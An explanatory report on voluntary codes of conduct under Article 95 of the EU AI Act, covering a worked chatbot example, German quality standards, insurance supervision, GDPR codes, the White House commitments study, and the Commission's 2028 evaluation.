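Suppose a furniture chain's website has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. The chain's developers built it on another firm's language model, and the chatbot carries the chain's name.

The General-Purpose AI Code concerns the firm that developed the model. The chain cannot sign the code for that firm but benefits indirectly, because the Act requires model providers to give technical information to companies that build on their models. The developer's signature does not show that the chatbot complies with the Act.

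The chain is both provider and deployer of the chatbot. Under Article 50(1), it must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The code on AI-generated content does not cover this duty, so the chain has to consult the Commission's guidelines on Article 50. According to Faegre Drinker, the guidelines also require an AI agent that deals with people to identify the person or company it acts for. This would apply if the chatbot could, for example, rebook a delivery by itself.

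Because the chatbot generates text, the chain can sign section 1 of the code, which covers marking. This section has simpler requirements for free-form text, which cannot carry embedded metadata. The chain will probably depend on the model's developer for the marking technique, so the two should agree in their contract who does what. Section 2 is irrelevant to the chatbot's answers about late deliveries, but would matter if the chain published a realistic artificial video of a well-known designer praising its sofas.

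Of the three, only a code of conduct under Article 95 would cover the quality of the service. In it, the chain could promise to connect 90% of customers who ask for a human to an employee within two minutes. If the chain advertised this promise and regularly broke it, a consumer authority could take action against it, but the chain could not be fined under the AI Act.

If the furniture chain instead buys a finished chatbot that a software company sells under its own name, the software company is the provider, so the duty to mark the output and section 1 of the code concern that company. The chain is only a deployer, but it can still write a code of conduct for how it uses the chatbot.

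## Have such codes been written, and is there evidence that they work?

No code of conduct citing Article 95 was known in December 2026. Web searches in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and one search of research preprints, found none. These were single queries and did not cover news archives, national laws or the papers of the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Companies do not have to register their codes, so one may well exist unnoticed on a trade association's website.

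Article 95 had applied for only four months by then, so the lack of codes is weak evidence against it. But companies could have written codes before it began to apply in August 2026. The Act had entered into force two years earlier, and a voluntary code needs no legal basis.

### What the authorities have done

Visible official promotion of the codes has been modest. RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, explains Article 95 to companies on its *Companion legislation* page and notes that the Commission cannot make these codes binding. The page links to the code of practice for general-purpose models and to several sets of Commission guidelines, but it lists no code of conduct. RTR also writes that a code "should" cover the themes in Article 95(2), although the article offers them only as examples.

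The European Commission's published questions and answers on the Act cover minimal-risk systems in one sentence, which does not mention codes. Elsewhere, Article 95 tends to appear as a single line in a summary of the Act's risk levels, as in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025). It is unclear whether any member state has specifically assigned an authority to promote codes.

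The Commission has given more prominence to the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative that invites providers and deployers to comply with the Act's key obligations. It presents the Pact as help with the transition to the new rules and does not link it to Article 95. Companies in the Pact prepare for duties that the law imposes or will impose, whereas a company with a code of conduct accepts requirements that the law may never impose on it. A pledge under the Pact could still serve both purposes if the company extended it to its low-risk systems.

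### Germany's quality standard and test marks

The closest thing to an Article 95 code is probably MISSION KI, a German quality standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold. Germany's digital ministry initiated the standard, and the German technology association VDE developed it with PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two organisations that specialise in AI testing. According to VDE's press release *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the partners presented the standard in Berlin in November 2025, together with an online testing portal.

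VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) sets out four steps. First, the company describes the system, its purpose and its limits. Second, it examines what damage could follow if the system failed to work as intended, which determines the most important quality criteria. Third, it assesses the system against criteria such as comprehensibility, fairness and reliability. The last step is a report on how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

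According to the OECD's *MISSION KI* entry in a catalogue of AI tools, the standard has six quality dimensions and is based on the EU expert group's ethics guidelines. Those guidelines come first in the list of themes in Article 95(2), but VDE doesn't mention Article 95 in either description. The standard is not a code, because it produces a report on the state of a system, whereas a code is a promise about how a company will behave. An association could combine the two by having its members promise to test their systems against the standard every year and publish the results, so that it would not have to invent its own criteria.

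Quality Digest's *New TÜV SÜD Test Mark for Low-Risk AI* (August 2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, offers a test mark for low-risk AI. The first uses include self-driving vehicles that move goods around a factory and software that reduces the energy wasted by automatic sliding doors. Testing depends on the application and can cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. TÜV SÜD calls the provision on codes Article 69, which was its number in the 2021 proposal. In the final Act, Article 69 is about member states' access to a pool of experts. The mark is not itself a code, because TÜV SÜD treats voluntary commitments by manufacturers as a future development that the mark takes into account.

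The company sells a separate certificate that a product meets some or all of the Act's general technical requirements. It states in an announcement on PresseBox, a press release portal, that the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or the CE marking. Manufacturers are meant to use it to prepare for the compulsory procedure.

### Insurance, where binding law does much of the work

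EIOPA, the EU authority for insurance and pensions, addressed its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) to national supervisors. The opinion covers insurers' AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, such as those for motor insurance pricing or claims handling. It does not cover systems for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, which the Act classes as high-risk.

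EIOPA expects insurers first to assess each system's impact, for example from the number of customers it affects and how autonomously it acts. They should then take proportionate measures on fairness and ethics, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Apart from fairness and ethics, these are close to the high-risk requirements that a code under Article 95(1) would draw on. EIOPA also wants customers to have a way to complain and seek redress if a system has harmed them.

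The opinion is not itself a voluntary code of conduct, and it mentions such codes once, without citing Article 95. EIOPA bases its expectations on binding insurance law and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. It stresses that the opinion neither adds requirements nor extends the Act's high-risk rules to all AI systems in insurance. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, warned that supervisors might still treat the draft's expectations as binding, and asked EIOPA to distinguish between internal and customer-facing systems. The final text includes that distinction among the criteria for assessing impact.

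For an insurer, a code on the same subjects would now add little unless it were more detailed, for instance by setting a maximum error rate for automated claims decisions. The same may be true in other sectors with strict supervisors. Codes can add more in retail, entertainment or office software, where no supervisor asks how a company manages its AI.

### Why a company might adopt a code

VDE lists the benefits of the MISSION KI standard as customer trust, market success, preparation for future rules, lower liability risks and protection of the manufacturer's reputation. It gives no figures for any of them, and it sells the assessment. Benedikt Pulver of TÜV SÜD reports that many companies already want voluntary assessments. This may be true, but TÜV SÜD also sells them.

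Procurement is the most tangible of the possible benefits. VDE argues that a common standard gives public buyers uniform criteria for comparing AI products, and that start-ups and smaller firms can use their test results in tenders. A code shared by a whole sector would be more useful to buyers than one a company wrote for itself, because bidders that use different indicators are hard to compare.

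Readiness matters mainly to providers of borderline systems, such as those that rely on the exemption in Article 6(3). The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and can add to it. In May 2026, it sent Parliament and the Council its report, *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on whether that list and the list of prohibited practices need revision. A provider that already keeps a technical file and a risk list would have less to do if its system became high-risk. But the Omnibus has just narrowed the high-risk class. RTR also noted that the Commission had not yet used its power to change the list, though RTR's page still describes the law before the Omnibus. Reclassification is therefore fairly unlikely for most companies.

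### Why it might not

Cost is the obvious reason not to adopt a code. A short code would cost less than meeting all the high-risk requirements, but someone would still have to collect the figures for its indicators. A company gets no legal benefit in return, and if it advertises its code, it takes on a risk under consumer law.

The European standards for the high-risk requirements are also late. RTR lists ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, from risk management and dataset quality to logging and cybersecurity. A company can write a code without them, but if it wants its code to match what high-risk providers will do, it may have to revise the code once the standards appear, which it could avoid by waiting.

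Finally, a company that wants to impress customers can instead get a test mark from a well-known testing company, which involves an outside check and fits on a product page. A code of conduct takes longer to explain, and customers have little reason to trust it if the company checks its own compliance. This may be why German organisations have produced a standard and a test mark for low-risk AI, while codes are hard to find.

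### The case for voluntary codes, and the case against

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) defended the codes in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, when the Act was still a proposal. They argued that codes could fill the gaps where law lags behind technology and where decisions by AI systems are legal but still deserve scrutiny. A maker of video games or spam filters might benefit from following the requirements on data quality and robustness, and a high-risk provider might want to go beyond its legal duties. They compared this with nutritional labels, which let a food company show that its product is healthy. Belotti (2022), in *I codici di condotta di cui alla Proposta di Regolamento UE*, explored the more ambitious idea of using codes to bring human rights back to the centre of the debate on AI.

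Mökander and colleagues were much less happy with the details. The proposal gave no guidance on whether or how anyone would assess adherence to a code, which they called "a missed opportunity". They particularly feared "ethics shopping", in which a company picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", in which it makes unsubstantiated claims about its systems to appear more ethical than it is. They proposed an independent body that would authorise auditors to check whether companies keep to their codes. They thought this was compatible with voluntary adoption, since a company can be free to adopt a code and still have to show that it follows the code after announcing it.

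The legislators did not adopt this idea, so the criticism applies to Article 95 as much as it did to the draft. Consumer law deals with part of the bluewashing problem, but only where a company has made a firm promise to consumers. It does not prevent ethics shopping, because a company that promises only what it already does will not break its promise.

Reliance on voluntary codes looks weakest on the environment. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the Act's list of environmental duties for AI companies "meager". Apart from the energy documentation for general-purpose models, it counts only the duty of providers of high-risk systems to report serious harm to the environment as an incident. Neither duty covers an AI system that is not high-risk. Yet a system's electricity use has little to do with its risk class, which depends on its purpose. A film recommender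 with 50 million users may well consume more than a high-risk tool that screens a few thousand CVs.

SDIA's criticism does not seem to have drawn a direct reply, but the Act's defenders could make two points. First, a binding limit would be premature without an official method of measurement. That is a good reason not to set limits yet, but it does not explain why providers of large AI systems need not publish even an estimate, when the Act already accepts estimates from providers of general-purpose models. Second, the Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and to consider whether binding measures are necessary. But this requirement concerns models, and leaves the systems built on them to Article 95.

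### Codes under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has provided for codes of conduct since 2018 and includes most of the procedures and oversight that Article 95 lacks. Under Article 40 of the GDPR, an association writes a code for its sector and submits it to a data protection authority, which approves it only if it contains sufficient safeguards. If the code concerns several member states, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, gives an opinion before the authority approves it. Article 41 provides for an accredited body that monitors the code's members and can suspend or exclude those who break it. The Board keeps a public register of approved codes.

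Members of an approved code can also use it to help show that they comply with the GDPR, and authorities take it into account when they decide on fines.

Even with these advantages, it took three years for the first codes covering several member states to win approval. The Belgian authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct in May 2021, and its French counterpart approved a code by the cloud association CISPE the following month. Both codes came from cloud providers, probably because the providers' customers had a legal reason to ask for one. The GDPR allows a business to entrust personal data only to providers that offer sufficient guarantees, and membership of an approved code can help a provider show that it does.

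A customer who buys a low-risk AI system has no such reason, because the Act does not require buyers to check their suppliers. This suggests slower uptake under Article 95 than under the GDPR, unless public buyers or large companies start to demand codes in their contracts. However, some of the delay under the GDPR was due to the approval procedure, which Article 95 does not require, so an association can adopt a code at its next meeting.

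### The White House commitments

The best numbers on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises come from the United States. In 2023, leading AI companies made public commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) developed a detailed scoring scheme from these commitments and used it to rate each company's publicly known actions.

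OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The researchers found many of the commitments so vague that it was unclear what would fulfil them. More than two years after the first companies signed, it was still highly uncertain from public information what they had done. The researchers blamed a design flaw, since nobody had created a way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them.

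These scores measure publicly visible action, so a company that does good work without disclosing it gets a low score. They also cannot show what the commitments achieved, because the study did not compare the signatories with similar companies that had made no commitments. A developer that already tested its models before 2023 would score well without having changed anything. Apple's result may partly reflect that it joined only in July 2024.

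Article 95 has the same flaw as the White House scheme. It is less vague about codes on the wider themes, which need clear objectives and indicators, but a code that borrows the high-risk requirements under paragraph 1 could be as vague as the White House commitments.

Public attention is harder to reproduce for an Article 95 code. The White House signatories include some of the most closely watched companies in the world, and researchers spent months checking on them. Few people would do that for an association of furniture shops. But furniture shops would be promising easier things, such as a short model card or a quick route to a human employee, and might keep a larger share of their promises.

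The authors note that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already follow some of their recommendations. Organisers can evidently improve a voluntary scheme's design without making it compulsory.

### The evaluation due in 2028

The European Commission's duty to evaluate codes of conduct differs from the other reviews in Article 112, as the text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk shows.

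| Paragraph of Article 112 | Subject | First due | What the Commission must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices | Yearly | Findings to Parliament and the Council |
| 2 | New high-risk areas, transparency rules, supervision | 2 August 2028 | Report to Parliament and the Council |
| 3 | The Act as a whole | 2 August 2029 | Public report to Parliament and the Council |
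| 5 | The AI Office | 2 August 2028 | Report to Parliament and the Council |
| 6 | Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | Public report to Parliament and the Council |
| 7 | Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | An evaluation, with no mention of a report |
| 13 | Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | Report to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee |

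If the Commission found that the codes had achieved nothing, paragraph 7 would not oblige it to tell Parliament, though it may publish its evaluation of the codes or include it in one of the other reports due on the same day. Paragraph 7 also covers only codes for systems that are not high-risk, so it does not apply to a code that sets energy targets for high-risk systems, which Article 95(2) allows.

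The Act says little about how to carry out these evaluations. Article 112(11) requires the AI Office to develop a methodology for all of them, but describes a methodology for judging how risky systems are and which lists they belong on. That will not help much in determining whether a code has changed what companies do.

To judge whether the codes work, the Commission would need to know how many systems they cover and how many they could have covered. The number of codes is not enough, because twenty codes could cover most of the customer-service chatbots in the EU or only one spam filter each. The Commission would also need each indicator measured before the code began and at regular intervals afterwards, ideally with an outside check on a sample, and it should ask what the code cost.

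The hardest part of judging whether a code works is finding out what would have happened without it. For example, 40 online shops might join a code and, over two years, raise the share of their recommendations that come with a reason from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If 40 similar shops outside the code went from 30% to 60% over the same period, perhaps because they all bought the same new software, the code can account for only 10 of those points. Even that may be too high, since the shops that joined were probably keener on transparency to begin with.

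The timing makes the first evaluation even harder. It falls eight months after the high-risk requirements begin to apply to Annex III systems, and on the same day they begin to apply to Annex I systems. The Commission will therefore have little experience of how high-risk providers meet the requirements, and little to compare the voluntary versions with. National authorities also cannot pass on data that companies never recorded. If a company adopts a code in 2027 without measuring its starting point, it will not be able to supply that measurement a year later.
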